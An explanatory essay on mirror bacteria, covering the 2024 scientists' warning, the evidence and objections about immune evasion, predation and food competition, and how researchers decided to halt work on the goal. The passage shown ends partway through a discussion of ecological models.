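# When scientists give up a line of research before it is possible: mirror bacteria, earlier halts and dangerous AI

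## What are mirror bacteria, and why did scientists come to fear them?

A mirror bacterium is a hypothetical microbe built wholly from molecules that are the mirror images of those in ordinary life. Nobody has made one or yet knows how to. In December 2024, 38 scientists working in nine countries, some of whom had once hoped to build such a cell, argued in the journal *Science* against making one. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) warned that mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants, whose immune systems would barely detect them, and might spread through the wild with few natural enemies. A 299-page technical report accompanied the article. Whether experts can give up a capability before anyone has it is also a question for other technologies, including artificial intelligence.

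### Molecules, components and organisms

Many molecules exist in two versions that contain the same atoms, joined in the same order, but are mirror images of each other. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Katarzyna Adamala, the synthetic biologist listed first on the warning, explains that a protein of reversed handedness cannot engage the molecules it normally works with, just as her left glove will not fit her right hand.

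The building blocks of DNA and proteins can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Every known organism builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. There are small exceptions, such as the few reversed amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) that some bacteria put into their cell walls, but no known organism is a mirror organism, with both its DNA and its proteins reversed. Evolution works by small steps and could not reverse everything at once, so a mirror organism could come only from a laboratory.

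People use "mirror life" to describe things with very different capabilities. Chemists have made and studied mirror molecules for decades. Michael Kay, a biochemist who develops mirror drugs and signed the warning, explains their appeal in University of Utah Health's *"Mirror Life" is Still a Hypothetical* (2024). Enzymes in the body can break down a protein drug within minutes, but they do not recognise its mirror image, which could last far longer. Chemists synthesise such a drug, and it cannot copy itself.

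The working parts of cells fall between single molecules and whole cells. Laboratories have built mirror versions of a few of these parts, including enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material, as the United Nations' scientific advisory board noted in a passage in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. They cannot yet build the most complex parts. None of the parts is alive, but some would bring a mirror cell closer, and scientists disagree about which ones they should not build.

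A mirror organism, by contrast, would feed, grow and divide. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) states that nobody has reported one and that mirror molecules are not a focus of concern.

Confusing these things can do harm. Participants in an expert roundtable held by the UK Government Office for Science in January 2025 feared that a ban on everything called "mirror life" would end useful work on drugs and materials (*Mirror life*, 2025). In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (2026), the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall see a precedent in the long dispute over "gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that give a microbe new abilities. People used that term for both harmless routine work and the creation of dangerous viruses, and the confusion even led to accusations of perjury in Congress.

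Imperiale and Casadevall did not sign the 2024 warning, so their verdict is a useful outside check. They assessed mirror biology using three questions they had devised for work on dangerous pathogens: whether the research addresses a serious threat to humanity, whether people with the right expertise have weighed its benefits and risks, and whether researchers can reduce its dangers. Most mirror molecules largely pass, although Imperiale and Casadevall want someone to monitor such durable substances for long-term effects. Mirror organisms do not pass, because there may be safer ways to make the same useful proteins and because even a remote chance of escape counts heavily when the possible harm is existential.

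### How far off a mirror bacterium is

Adamala and colleagues judged the capability "likely at least a decade away", and thought it would take large investments and major technical advances. The National Academies' *Mirror life* (2025), a presentation the warning's authors gave in April 2025, estimates 10 to 30 years. They expected it to take 15 to 30 years with no special push, and something over 10 with a programme of $500 million to $1 billion, which they compared to the Human Genome Project. Kay also estimates one to three decades, but assumes that a large international consortium makes the goal a priority. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a wider range of 10 to 50 years. Jack Szostak, another signatory, explains there that much depends on how many of the steps turn out to be hard.

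Some of this spread comes from uncertainty about funding and willingness to do the work. The authors said in 2025 that few researchers were actively working towards mirror bacteria, so a forecast of what happens "by default" is partly a forecast of how many people will try, which the warning was meant to change. The rest comes from not knowing how hard the work is. No one has assembled a living cell of either handedness from non-living parts, so forecasters have no finished project to extrapolate from. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, point out that a breakthrough can turn a major obstacle into a minor one, while steps that look simple can prove hard. Their estimate is "within the next few decades". Progress also comes from people with other aims, such as making longer-lasting drugs or building an ordinary cell from scratch, and their pace has little to do with interest in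 mirror life.

Nearly all these figures come from people who signed the warning or worked on the technical report. WHO's "at least a decade" repeats their estimate, so the agreement between sources is weaker evidence than it looks. In a *Nature* article opposing hard limits on basic research, Ting Zhu, a chemist who makes mirror molecules, noted that views on the timing differ (Zhu, 2025). *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) quotes scientists whose reactions range from terror at the thought of an escape to complete unconcern, because no one has come close to making such a thing. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, told Cara that researchers are "nowhere near" the integration a living mirror cell would need, and that much of what people say about its behaviour is still speculative.

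A remote danger can still be a grave one, though, and the core of the 2024 argument concerns what would follow if somebody succeeded.

### The case for danger

The argument is a chain of claims, and the evidence changes in kind from one to the next.

Viruses, predators and immune cells detect and attack bacteria by latching on to particular molecules, and the fit depends on handedness. Researchers can test this without a mirror organism by exposing natural enzymes and cells to mirror molecules that already exist. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted the enzymes that normally cut proteins up for the immune system to inspect, and did not reliably provoke antibodies. Cooper and Sweere describe a test in pond water in which researchers could still recover a short piece of mirror DNA after a year, while its natural counterpart lasted a day. This part of the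 case for concern is solid. Even a sceptic who presented slides to the National Academies granted that mirror proteins provoke weaker immune reactions than natural ones.

Inferring from single molecules how a whole bacterium would behave is less certain. Adamala and colleagues state without qualification that mirror bacteria would resist the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria. A virus needs the cell it enters to read its genes, and a mirror cell could not read them. Cooper and Sweere call these viruses the most common cause of bacterial death, so this claim matters a good deal. Adamala and colleagues write only that mirror bacteria "may be" resistant to single-celled predators and to most of the antibiotics that rival microbes release.

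Predictions about human infection rest partly on evidence from rare diseases. The immune system has a fast first line, which recognises molecular patterns common to many germs and raises an alarm, and a slower, more adaptable second line, which includes antibodies. The second line generally needs both the alarm and chopped-up pieces of the invader's proteins. A mirror bacterium might not trigger the alarm, and its proteins might not get chopped up. Some children are born with a defect in one of these two functions. Cooper and Sweere report mortality of 40% or more for two such disorders, despite aggressive treatment, and they expect reversed handedness to impair a broader range of defences than either disorder does. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist and signatory, told a 2025 conference audience that everyone would have "a series of profound immune deficiencies" towards this one form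 of life, according to DeMarco, in *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*.

Cooper and Sweere acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect. Patients with these disorders fall ill from natural germs, which have ways of clinging to tissue and invading it that probably would not work in mirror form. Cooper and Sweere reply that bacteria can enter without them, since small breaches in the body's linings are common, and that steady growth could harm a host through sheer numbers. They also raise a further uncertainty, which seems to me harder to argue away.

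The surviving defences could make up for part of the loss if they work alongside the impaired ones. But if the defences work in sequence, one broken step could disable everything after it, and nobody knows which description fits better.

Mirror bacteria would pose little threat if they could not find enough food. Much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them, but some nutrients have no handedness, and ordinary bacteria can grow on those in the laboratory. The authors infer that mirror bacteria could too, and that soil, fresh water and the bodies of hosts contain enough of these nutrients. Yasmine Belkaid, president of the Institut Pasteur and a signatory, told the American Association of Immunologists that this was among the findings with the biggest implications, because earlier thinking had assumed a scarcer supply. In their April 2025 presentation, the authors predicted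 that mirror bacteria would reproduce somewhat more slowly than ordinary bacteria but die at a substantially lower rate, so their population could still grow. Kay is more guarded than some of his co-authors and sees "a real possibility" that mirror bacteria would struggle to find enough to eat. Researchers have since disputed both the claim that there would be enough food and the claim that mirror bacteria would lack predators.

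The last claim is that nobody could remove mirror bacteria once they had settled in the environment. The evidence for this is mostly an analogy and an argument about logistics. Deepa Agashe, who studies bacterial evolution in Bangalore, compares them in DeMarco's report to an invasive species that nothing eats. Adamala and colleagues add that no one could deploy drugs, resistant crops or other countermeasures across whole ecosystems. The comparison with invasive species makes lasting spread plausible but doesn't show how likely it is. Cooper and Sweere accept that many arrivals in a new place might fail, but they worry about the few that would not. They also don't trust containment. They cite a study of roughly 70 incidents between 1975 and 2016 in which human action exposed people to high-risk pathogens, most of them accidents, and note that someone could deliberately undo safeguards built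 into an organism.

The authors don't put a probability on the whole chain of claims. They "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, and they call their analysis "necessarily uncertain". Kay says there is too little information for a definitive estimate. The worst outcome requires every claim to hold, so doubt about any one of them makes it less likely, although the authors argue that a bacterium with fewer hosts and habitats could still do irreversible harm. The recommendation rests mainly on comparing the risk with the benefits. The main practical use for mirror bacteria would be to produce mirror drugs, which chemists can make by other means. Because there is so little to gain, even a modest chance of permanent catastrophe is a good reason to stop.

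### What would still work, and Perrin's objection

The authors expect mirror bacteria to meet some resistance. Drying and extreme temperatures would kill them as they do other bacteria, and they would still have to compete for food. Inside the body, scavenging immune cells called macrophages can swallow latex beads and asbestos fibres without any specific recognition, so they might swallow a mirror bacterium too, and the reactive oxygen they use to destroy what they swallow would harm it. Parts of the complement system, a set of blood proteins that attack microbes, do not need a trigger of a particular handedness. Cooper and Sweere list these as exceptions to the general rule that immune defences would be impaired.

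One known bacterium has a capsule made of mirror-image amino acids, and a vaccine based on that material produced antibodies that helped immune cells engulf the bacterium. From this example, Imperiale and Casadevall conclude that mammals are "not completely defenseless", but they doubt that anyone would want to depend on this kind of response, which works without help from the immune system's T cells.

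Cooper and Sweere expect two existing families of antibiotics to remain potent against mirror bacteria, and think chemists could make mirror versions of others. New vaccines might also be possible.

David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, objected in a reply to the *Science* article, which AAI summarises, that it gave readers an inflated view of the danger, although he found the technical report more reasoned. He wanted a deeper discussion of how the immune system might respond, the complex factors that make a germ virulent, and the many drugs available. He has since told BBC Science Focus that short mirror proteins provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that mirror versions of existing antibiotics would be relatively straightforward to make. He thinks drug-resistant germs that evolve naturally or jump from animals to people are a worse threat.

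Perrin and the signatories agree on more of the facts than the tone suggests. Both accept that some antibiotics would work, and the phrase "did not reliably provoke antibodies" is compatible with strong responses in some studies. They disagree about how much protection partial defences would give. The signatories have the stronger case on drugs. Antibiotics usually clear an infection together with the immune system, and Cooper and Sweere point out that severely immunocompromised patients can die despite potent treatment. WHO expects only a few existing antibiotics to be useful, and *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* supports this with computer modelling.

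Perrin's point about immunity is harder to dismiss. A reaction to a purified fragment does not show that a body could clear a growing infection, but much of the evidence against his view also comes from purified molecules. His objection barely weakens the environmental claim, though, because medicines for people would do little to protect wildlife or soil.

The sceptic at the National Academies went further and also questioned the environmental claim. The sceptic argued that the hazard rests mostly on two suppositions, that mirror life would have few predators and that immune systems would fail to recognise it, and that the probability of catastrophe is "likely much lower than has been argued". Neither the sceptic's slides nor the warning includes a figure for that probability. The sceptic called for much more research before anyone considers a moratorium. The signatories want the halt first,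 with research on the risks going ahead without any mirror organism.

### Early halt, moratorium and ban

The 2024 warning called for an early halt, a decision by researchers to stop work towards a capability before anyone has it. Imperiale and Casadevall contrast this with the dispute over gain-of-function research, which began only after laboratories had produced bird flu viruses that could pass between mammals.

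A moratorium is a halt that lasts until a stated date or until some condition is met, while a ban is permanent unless somebody repeals it. People often associate moratoria with voluntary restraint, though the distinction has little to do with enforcement. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who signed the warning, calls a moratorium "a semi-voluntary thing" in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025). He expects only well-meaning researchers to join one, and would rather track purchases of the relevant materials.

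The warning has features of both a ban and a moratorium. It recommends that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria "not be permitted", which Imperiale and Casadevall describe as a call for a ban. But it would lift the restriction if "compelling evidence emerges" that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers, which makes it a moratorium with no end date. J. Craig Venter, a genomics pioneer and another signatory, set a different condition. In *Risks of mirror bacteria*, a page from the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI), he supports a halt "until we can better understand the risks".

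Under Venter's condition, better knowledge of any kind would reopen the decision, whereas the joint text would require good evidence of safety, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to resume. Evidence that the danger was smaller than previously thought, but still not small, might therefore meet Venter's condition but not the joint text's.

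## How did the people working towards mirror cells decide to stop?

The central worry behind the 2024 warning had appeared in *Science* 32 years earlier. In 1992 three researchers at the Scripps Research Institute in California reported that they had made an HIV enzyme in both its natural and its mirror form, and that each version cut only molecules of the matching handedness. James Brewster and Michael Laskowski Jr., chemists at Purdue University, sent the journal a reply, which McCarty and Moorhouse quote in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (2024). Brewster and Laskowski thought the result obvious and were more interested in its implications. They wrote that mirror organisms would be as viable in the laboratory as ordinary ones, and that any that escaped "would have a built-in immunity to attack from ‘normal’ life". They advised anyone hoping to make such life to think hard about this before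 starting, and to expect trouble from the public, politicians and their own colleagues.

The letter had little effect. David Relman, who later helped lead the review of the risks, says that synthetic biologists did not seriously consider the threat because a whole mirror microbe seemed so far beyond a single mirror protein. He told Ornes, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026), that this was "almost a solely theoretical argument" twenty years ago.

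In 2010 the magazine *Wired* returned to the subject and asked George Church, one of the best-known figures in genetics, about mirror germs. He first answered that they could not infect people. The article did raise an ecological danger, that a mirror microbe able to live on sunlight might wipe out life as we know it. Church signed the warning 14 years later, which covered both the medical and the environmental danger.

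### Money for the goal

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met for four days in Northern Virginia to suggest daring projects that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) might fund. Mirror bacteria were one of the favourites. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, was there and told Ornes that "everybody—everybody—thought this was cool."

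Mirror cells appealed to researchers partly for practical reasons. Companies grow bacteria in vats to make drugs and other chemicals, and viruses that infect bacteria can ruin a whole vat at great cost. Those viruses probably could not infect a mirror bacterium. *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, by Adamala and Glass, also mentions drugs that the body would not break down and the chance to study living cells with much less contamination. The two biologists had started on mirror cells around 2018, when they and others launched Build-a-Cell, a network of researchers who want to construct a living cell from scratch. Katarzyna Adamala gave a more intellectual motive in Zadeh, *The Doomsday Organism* (2026), saying that anyone who could make a mirror cell could make anything and would understand every step that life requires.

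Later in 2019, a team that included Adamala won a set of linked NSF grants. Zadeh puts the total at around $4 million, and *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) does too, while McCarty and Moorhouse give $3 million. The stated aim was to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". The applicants had therefore thought of safety, but nobody had yet studied whether such a cell could be made safe.

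China's National Natural Science Foundation also paid for work on a mirror version of the system by which cells turn genes into proteins. The European Commission and Germany's research ministry funded MirrorBio, a European consortium with similar goals. Some chemists named a mirror organism as an eventual goal. Michael Kay's laboratory in Utah described its long-term goal as a step towards "ultimately creating a fully synthetic mirror-image organism". Eric Kool, a chemist at Stanford, wrote on his website that he would build a mirror cell if someone gave him $1 billion and a decade, because it "would be fun, and likely useful as well". As late as 2023, Richard Payne of the University of Sydney and his colleagues called mirror life one of the ultimate applications of mirror proteins, in a review that Zadeh quotes.

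Glass says so many able people missed the danger because science is divided into specialties. Chemists did not know how far biologists had come in building cells of ordinary handedness, and biologists did not realise how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become. Nobody had seriously examined the immune problem that earlier writers had raised. "There was not an immunologist or an infectious disease person in the room," he says of the 2019 meeting. Ethicists attended, but they could not weigh a hazard that none of the scientists there had described.

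### The search for a mistake

The concern about mirror cells came from outside the field. Around 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, began compiling files on biological catastrophes, and someone on its biosecurity staff suggested looking at mirror life. In 2019, the year of the NSF workshop, it began funding Kevin Esvelt of the MIT Media Lab to study biosecurity questions, including mirror life. In 2013 Esvelt had pioneered the use of the gene-editing tool CRISPR to build a gene drive, which spreads a genetic change through a whole population, and he had argued almost immediately for limits on its use.

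Esvelt read about how fast microbes grow, what eats them and how bodies fight them, and became more worried. He was not an expert in most of these subjects, so he began calling people who were. One night in February 2022, at a restaurant outside Washington, he explained the problem to Relman, hoping Relman would point out something he had missed. Relman went home to California troubled and took the problem to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he knew well. He wanted one of them to say that they had already thought about this and that his logic was wrong. "At every turn, that did not happen," he told Ornes. Something about the problem was new to each person he consulted.

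Relman then worked with Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate in Chicago, and a growing group that included Adamala. Their work became a formal investigation through late 2023 and early 2024. The organisers asked experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. The group eventually included experts in human, animal and plant immunity, plant disease, microbial ecology, evolution, synthetic biology, biosecurity and the detection of life on other planets.

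In the *Science* article, Adamala and colleagues write that most of them were sceptical at first. Their reasons differed. Szostak explains in *The story of mirror life* that he first thought causing disease takes highly evolved equipment, which would not work in a mirror bacterium. According to Glass, many of the authors assumed that the bacteria would starve outside a laboratory. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh who heard about the subject in 2024, was unconcerned because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. "Who cares if it's a mirror?" he remembers thinking. He changed his mind when he looked at the steps that come before antibodies, beginning with the detection of an invader.

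Adamala told Zadeh that her change of mind "was very gradual" and that nobody came to her and announced that the work would kill everyone. She had shared in the NSF money, and she also did biosafety work on other technologies, which is why the group invited her to its early discussions. But "I wasn't even the one that brought up the risks first," she told Ornes, adding that she was embarrassed to admit it.

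Glass was persuaded faster. In early 2024 Relman came to see him with James Wagstaff, a structural biologist who worked for Open Philanthropy, and they asked whether Glass's speciality, synthetic cells, could lead to mirror life. At first Glass thought it could not be real. They went through arguments and counterarguments, and the longer this lasted, he says, "the more I started feeling ill". He came to think that much of his work over the previous 20 years could be preparing the way for a catastrophe.

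Stanford CISAC's *Health Policy Forum* quotes Relman as saying that after several years, the group was "unable to disprove" that mirror organisms could threaten a great deal of life. That is weaker than proof of danger. With no mirror bacterium to test, the reviewers could only look for errors in the reasoning and check parts of it against experiments on molecules, and a plausible argument can pass those checks without being true. But their failure to refute the argument deserves some weight, because they had good reasons to want a refutation and several had begun with one in mind.

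### Why they worked in private

The group spent well over two years on the question before the public heard of it, largely because its members saw their task as looking for a mistake. If they had found one, there would have been nothing to announce. McCarty and Moorhouse also touch on a general difficulty in biosecurity, which is deciding whether and when to publicise a danger, since publicity can reach people who want to cause harm.

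In the second half of 2024, while writing its report, the group began to brief people privately. Relman spoke to officials at the White House, the defence community and the National Security Agency. Members of the group met the NSF and the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Glass says the group also briefed the United Nations, the British and Singaporean governments and Brazilian science funders, and reached the Chinese government "indirectly". "We were trying to not blindside anybody," he says. He also addressed the security committee of an engineering-biology consortium, whose members had to keep the briefing confidential for a few weeks. Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist who was on the call, told Zadeh that she had never seen Glass really worried before, and that she was horrified.

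Working this way had drawbacks. Payne and his colleagues published their hopes for mirror life in 2023, when the group was already alarmed about it. Most outside critics could not examine the full case until it was finished and had 38 authors. The authors tried to make up for this by asking other scientists to find any flaws they had missed and by offering their recommendations as a starting point for discussion.

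The article and the technical report appeared on 12 December 2024. The signatories included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. The report is far more tentative than the headlines. McCarty and Moorhouse note that it uses "may" and "possible" hundreds of times. *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* ran stories, and scientists reacted with excitement and dread. Zoloth was shocked at how little the wider public noticed. Brewster and Laskowski had told the makers of mirror life to prepare for trouble with the public, but there has been very little.

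### What they gave up and what they kept

The signatories who had worked towards a mirror cell gave up the goal. Adamala, Glass and Kay had all held it, and now say that nobody should make one, even with safeguards built in. Ireland reports that the American, Chinese and European projects "have been scaled back or abandoned", but he does not say which were abandoned. The NSF had awarded its grants five years before the warning, so the researchers had probably spent much of the money by then. According to Ireland, the authors believe that no one is now actively trying to create mirror bacteria.

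The scientists kept much more of their research than they gave up. Adamala and colleagues ask for no new restrictions on making mirror proteins and genetic material for drugs or research tools, as long as the aim is not to make a mirror bacterium. Kay can go on developing mirror drugs. They also want most research on synthetic cells of ordinary handedness to continue, which is the main work of both Adamala's and Glass's laboratories. They favour research on how the immune system responds to mirror molecules, and on ways to detect mirror bacteria in case someone makes them anyway.

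The proposal would also restrict some components that fall between the harmless molecules and a mirror cell, such as a complete set of the cell's genes or proteins. This restriction affects people who never wanted to build an organism, and some of them, including Ting Zhu, object to it.

Adamala and Glass compare the goal with experiments on live smallpox virus and nuclear tests in the open environment, which governments already restrict. The comparison is fair in terms of danger, but those restrictions applied to things that people could already do and that some states valued highly. The mirror-cell researchers gave up a distant goal. They had no working organism, no product and no patients waiting for one, and Adamala and Glass themselves say that very few laboratories were interested. The halt was therefore a mild test of scientists' willingness to give things up, though the decision was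 not trivial for people who had planned careers around the work.

### Did self-regulation work, and was it luck?

In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), Adamala writes that the case "shows that the system works to self-regulate", because scientists found the problem and stopped in time. But she adds that they were lucky, and that "relying on luck should not be standard procedure".

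Her claim about self-regulation is true in one sense. Scientists raised the concern, tested it and acted on it, some against their own plans, without a government or an accident forcing them to. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity scholar at King's College London, calls this "a textbook case of responsible science". She argues that developers usually consult the public when a technology is nearly ready to sell, by which time careers and large sums depend on it and nothing will change.

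But if "the system" means the ordinary workings of science, it failed for most of the 32 years. A leading journal printed the warning in 1992. In 2019 a major public funder held a workshop on high-risk ideas, with ethicists present, and chose mirror bacteria as a project to support. Neither the applicants nor the funder examined the 1992 warning. The correction began with a philanthropic organisation that was paying people to look for possible catastrophes, and with a gene-drive researcher who had no mirror-life project of his own.

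Ignoring the letter arguably did no harm in 1992, when nobody could have acted on it. It became a problem in 2019, when the work was close enough to attract millions of dollars and nobody was responsible for revisiting the old warning. Adamala's remedy is to train researchers to spot dangers in their own work, or to have a colleague with the right expertise review it early on. That would have helped at the workshop. Yet Brewster and Laskowski, who were chemists, saw the outline of the problem without such help. Spotting the danger was easier than making sure that somebody followed it up once the technology had caught up with the speculation.

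The discovery of the danger looks less lucky than Adamala suggests, because it happened more than once. Chemists recognised part of the danger in 1992, and a magazine described another part in 2010. Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025) recall in *Building Decision Points Into Research’s Slipperiest Slopes* that around 2020, separately from Esvelt's inquiries, five academics formed a group to discuss the ethics of working with mirror life's building blocks. Two of the five, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, later signed the warning. If Esvelt had never made his calls, someone else might well have recognised the danger, though perhaps years later.

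The larger piece of luck was that mirror cells are so hard to make. The group reached a public recommendation less than three years after Esvelt's dinner with Relman, when mirror cells were still an estimated decade or more away. If the work had been easy enough to finish within the first grant, the same people following the same procedures would have learned of the danger too late. McCarty and Moorhouse also consider it lucky that preventing mirror life does not mean blocking a whole field or a hugely valuable technology. A different dangerous technology might have neither advantage.

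### Does the signatories' stake make them more believable?

People tend to trust a warning more when the person giving it has something to lose. Adamala had money and several years invested in mirror cells, and Kay had made creating one his laboratory's ultimate goal. If they had defended the work, outsiders could have attributed that to self-interest. Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms at the University of Texas, rejects the alarm. His incentive is the more usual one, since he fears that restrictions will stifle useful research. This doesn't make him wrong, but it makes Adamala's and Kay's testimony more striking than his.

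The point applies to only some of the 38, however. The immunologists and ecologists had no mirror-cell research to give up, and their opinion counts because of what they know. The list of names is also a poor guide to how many experts would agree after hearing the same arguments, because Relman began with experts he knew and people who remain unconvinced do not sign warnings.

Critics have also pointed out that some of those warning about mirror life have a stake in the issue. Several signatories helped found the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that supports work on the risk and whose backers include Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving has ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does most good. Zadeh connects its interest in mirror life to longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in today's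 decisions, which can make preventing even a very unlikely extinction a priority. Alexander Titus, a member of the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, told Zadeh that mirror life distracts from "real, measurable" threats and that biosecurity is starting to resemble "the boy who cried wolf".

The funding helps to explain why anyone asked the question, and it may affect how much attention the answer gets. It matters much less to whether the answer is right, since any laboratory can check whether an enzyme cuts a mirror protein. JCVI states that neither the institute nor the staff involved received funding for the research. Imperiale and Casadevall, who were not part of the group, reached the same conclusion about mirror organisms.

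The signatories' interests matter more in judging which research they chose to give up. Renouncing mirror bacteria also protected related research, which many of them do for a living. Kay told Discover Magazine that "we really don't want to hamper those promising applications", meaning mirror drugs and related work, and he expects at most minor inconvenience for the people doing it. Adamala and Glass argue openly that the best way to keep synthetic biology productive is to avoid a disaster and the loss of public trust that would follow. They may be right about all of this. But their claim that the related research is safe needs more checking by people outside the field than their warning about mirror bacteria, because it favours their current work, while the warning went against their earlier ambitions.

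## Could nature digest, starve or outcompete mirror bacteria?

The reviewers spent more than two years looking for a mistake in the case against mirror bacteria. Since they published, other people have re-examined two of its claims: that mirror bacteria would have few predators and would find enough to eat.

These claims are easy to confuse because reversed handedness would be a barrier in both directions. A predator in a pond might not be able to digest a mirror bacterium, which would help the bacterium spread. But the bacterium might not be able to use most of the food in the pond, which would hold it back. Living things can sometimes use molecules of the wrong handedness. This ability would make mirror bacteria less dangerous if predators had it, but more dangerous if the mirror bacteria had it themselves.

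### Could predators digest them?

Single-celled organisms called protists and tiny animals such as roundworms eat bacteria in soil and water. *Mirror Organisms Are Not Immune to Predation*, an online forum post written with Google's AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro, argues that such predators could adapt to mirror prey more easily than people had assumed. It goes through the main kinds of food in a cell.

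The writer described fats as largely without handedness, so a predator could burn them straight away, and said they supply about a quarter of the calories in a common gut bacterium. That energy might keep a predator going while it evolved ways to use the rest. Sugars supply far fewer calories, but bacteria have evolved the ability to use mirror glucose at least twice, even though it is very rare in nature. The writer took this as a sign that the step is not very hard. Proteins supply about two-thirds of the calories. Many organisms already have enzymes called racemases, which convert amino acids from one handedness to the other, and evolution might adapt these for use on mirror prey. The writer concluded that mirror organisms would probably still have a large competitive advantage, but that nature might settle into a balance with them more readily than expected.

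A commenter, djbinder, replied that using a small molecule is only the last stage of eating a cell. (This was evidently Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving, who had helped to write the 2024 technical report.) A racemase works on single amino acids, so a predator would first have to cut up the mirror proteins, which its existing enzymes cannot do, and then carry the pieces into its own cells. Mirror amino acids are also toxic to many organisms. Racemases work in both directions, so a predator that did not control them tightly could fill its own cells with the wrong form.

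Binder also corrected the post's chemistry. The fats it describes are triglycerides, which mainly store energy in animals and other multicellular organisms, and most bacteria contain none. Bacterial membranes consist of other lipids, which do have handedness. Some of the fatty acids in those lipids probably have no handedness, but a predator would have to split them off before it could burn them. This undermines the most important part of the original argument, because the fats were supposed to feed the predator while it adapted to everything else.

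Binder quoted a passage about roundworms from the technical report to show how much adaptation that would take. One well-studied species uses many dozens of enzymes to break down the bacteria it eats. Breaking down even glycogen, a simple store of sugar, takes two. Binder and his co-authors doubted that roundworms could evolve equivalent enzymes for mirror glycogen even over millions of years. The post's writer thanked him and added a note at the top directing readers to his reply.

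In their October 2026 primer, Cooper and Sweere sound more open to the idea and think it "seems evolutionarily feasible" for protists to break down mirror food. Protists reproduce faster than worms, which gives them more generations in which to evolve. The technical report, which Vaughn Cooper also worked on, is more pessimistic about protists. It groups them with animals and expects both to need new proteins and new chemical pathways, which would take much longer to evolve than a handful of mutations. The two positions are still compatible, because breaking down some mirror substances is much less than living on whole mirror cells, and "feasible" gives no timescale.

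Cooper and Sweere doubt that the adaptation would come in time to help. A protist gains nothing from being able to use mirror food until such food is plentiful, so natural selection for the ability would be weak until mirror bacteria were already common. Mirror bacteria, by contrast, would be under strong selection to use food of the wrong handedness, because it would surround them from the first day. Predators might therefore adapt only after an invasion had succeeded. Cooper and Sweere think viruses are even less likely to catch up, because only a mirror virus could infect mirror bacteria, and they consider it highly unlikely that natural selection would produce one.

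A predator can still kill a mirror bacterium without getting any nutrition from it. Another reader of the forum post asked whether the tiny animals that graze on plankton would be any less likely to eat mirror microbes because they could not digest them. The person who answered did not know, but expected the grazers to eventually evolve to avoid mirror microbes.

According to Cooper and Sweere, protists would probably be bad at following the chemical trails of mirror prey, and their enzymes could not digest the mirror cells they did swallow. But Cooper and Sweere do not describe what would happen to a swallowed cell. It might come out alive, or it might die from something unrelated to handedness. The difference could be large, because a protist that lived on ordinary bacteria and killed mirror ones by accident would not need to evolve, and would not starve when mirror bacteria became rare.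 In discussing possible countermeasures, Cooper and Sweere note that a predator with only one kind of prey usually cannot wipe it out, because the predator's own numbers collapse first, whereas a predator with other food can wipe out a prey locally.

### Could mirror bacteria find enough food?

The signatories argued that mirror bacteria could live on nutrients without handedness. Cooper and Sweere point out that bacteria can take up nitrogen, phosphorus and sulphur as simple ions, which mirror bacteria could use as easily as ordinary bacteria do. The main possible shortage is of food containing carbon, such as sugars, and they expect this shortage to slow the growth of mirror bacteria without starving them.

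They also mention a gap in the evidence about whether natural substances might poison a mirror cell, which would be surrounded by dozens that were foreign to it. The limited research on the reverse case, in which ordinary bacteria meet mirror molecules, suggests that the molecules do harm only at concentrations higher than any in nature.

Mirror bacteria therefore look unlikely to starve outright. But they would also have to compete with the bacteria already eating the same food, and popular accounts give opposite impressions of which would win. Ireland, summarising the technical report, writes that viruses and protists might not recognise mirror bacteria, "meaning they outcompete naturally occurring cells". Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* introduces new modelling by saying that natural cells would outcompete mirror ones in the wild.

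### What the ecological models assume and find

In 2026 Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues modelled this competition mathematically in *Ecological constraints to mirror life*. The team works mainly in Barcelona, around the complex-systems researcher Ricard Solé, but includes Víctor de Lorenzo, a biotechnologist in Madrid. Reacting to the 2024 warning for Spain's Science Media Centre, de Lorenzo compared scientists who create a danger, warn of it and then offer to manage it to a firefighter who starts fires. He wanted more attention to possible benefits and authors from more countries, but he also urged caution because mirror life would be a step into the unknown.

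The models divide food into three pools. Ordinary and mirror bacteria can use food that has no handedness equally well. Ordinary bacteria are better at using natural-handed food. Mirror-handed food would suit mirror bacteria, but hardly any exists in nature. In the models, the researchers let a community of ordinary bacteria settle into a steady state, add a few mirror bacteria and work out whether their numbers increase.

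In a steady state, ordinary bacteria have eaten the food down to the level at which their births just equal their deaths. Mirror bacteria arriving at that point can use less of the remaining food, so they reproduce more slowly. If they die at the same rate as the ordinary bacteria, their deaths outnumber their births and they disappear.

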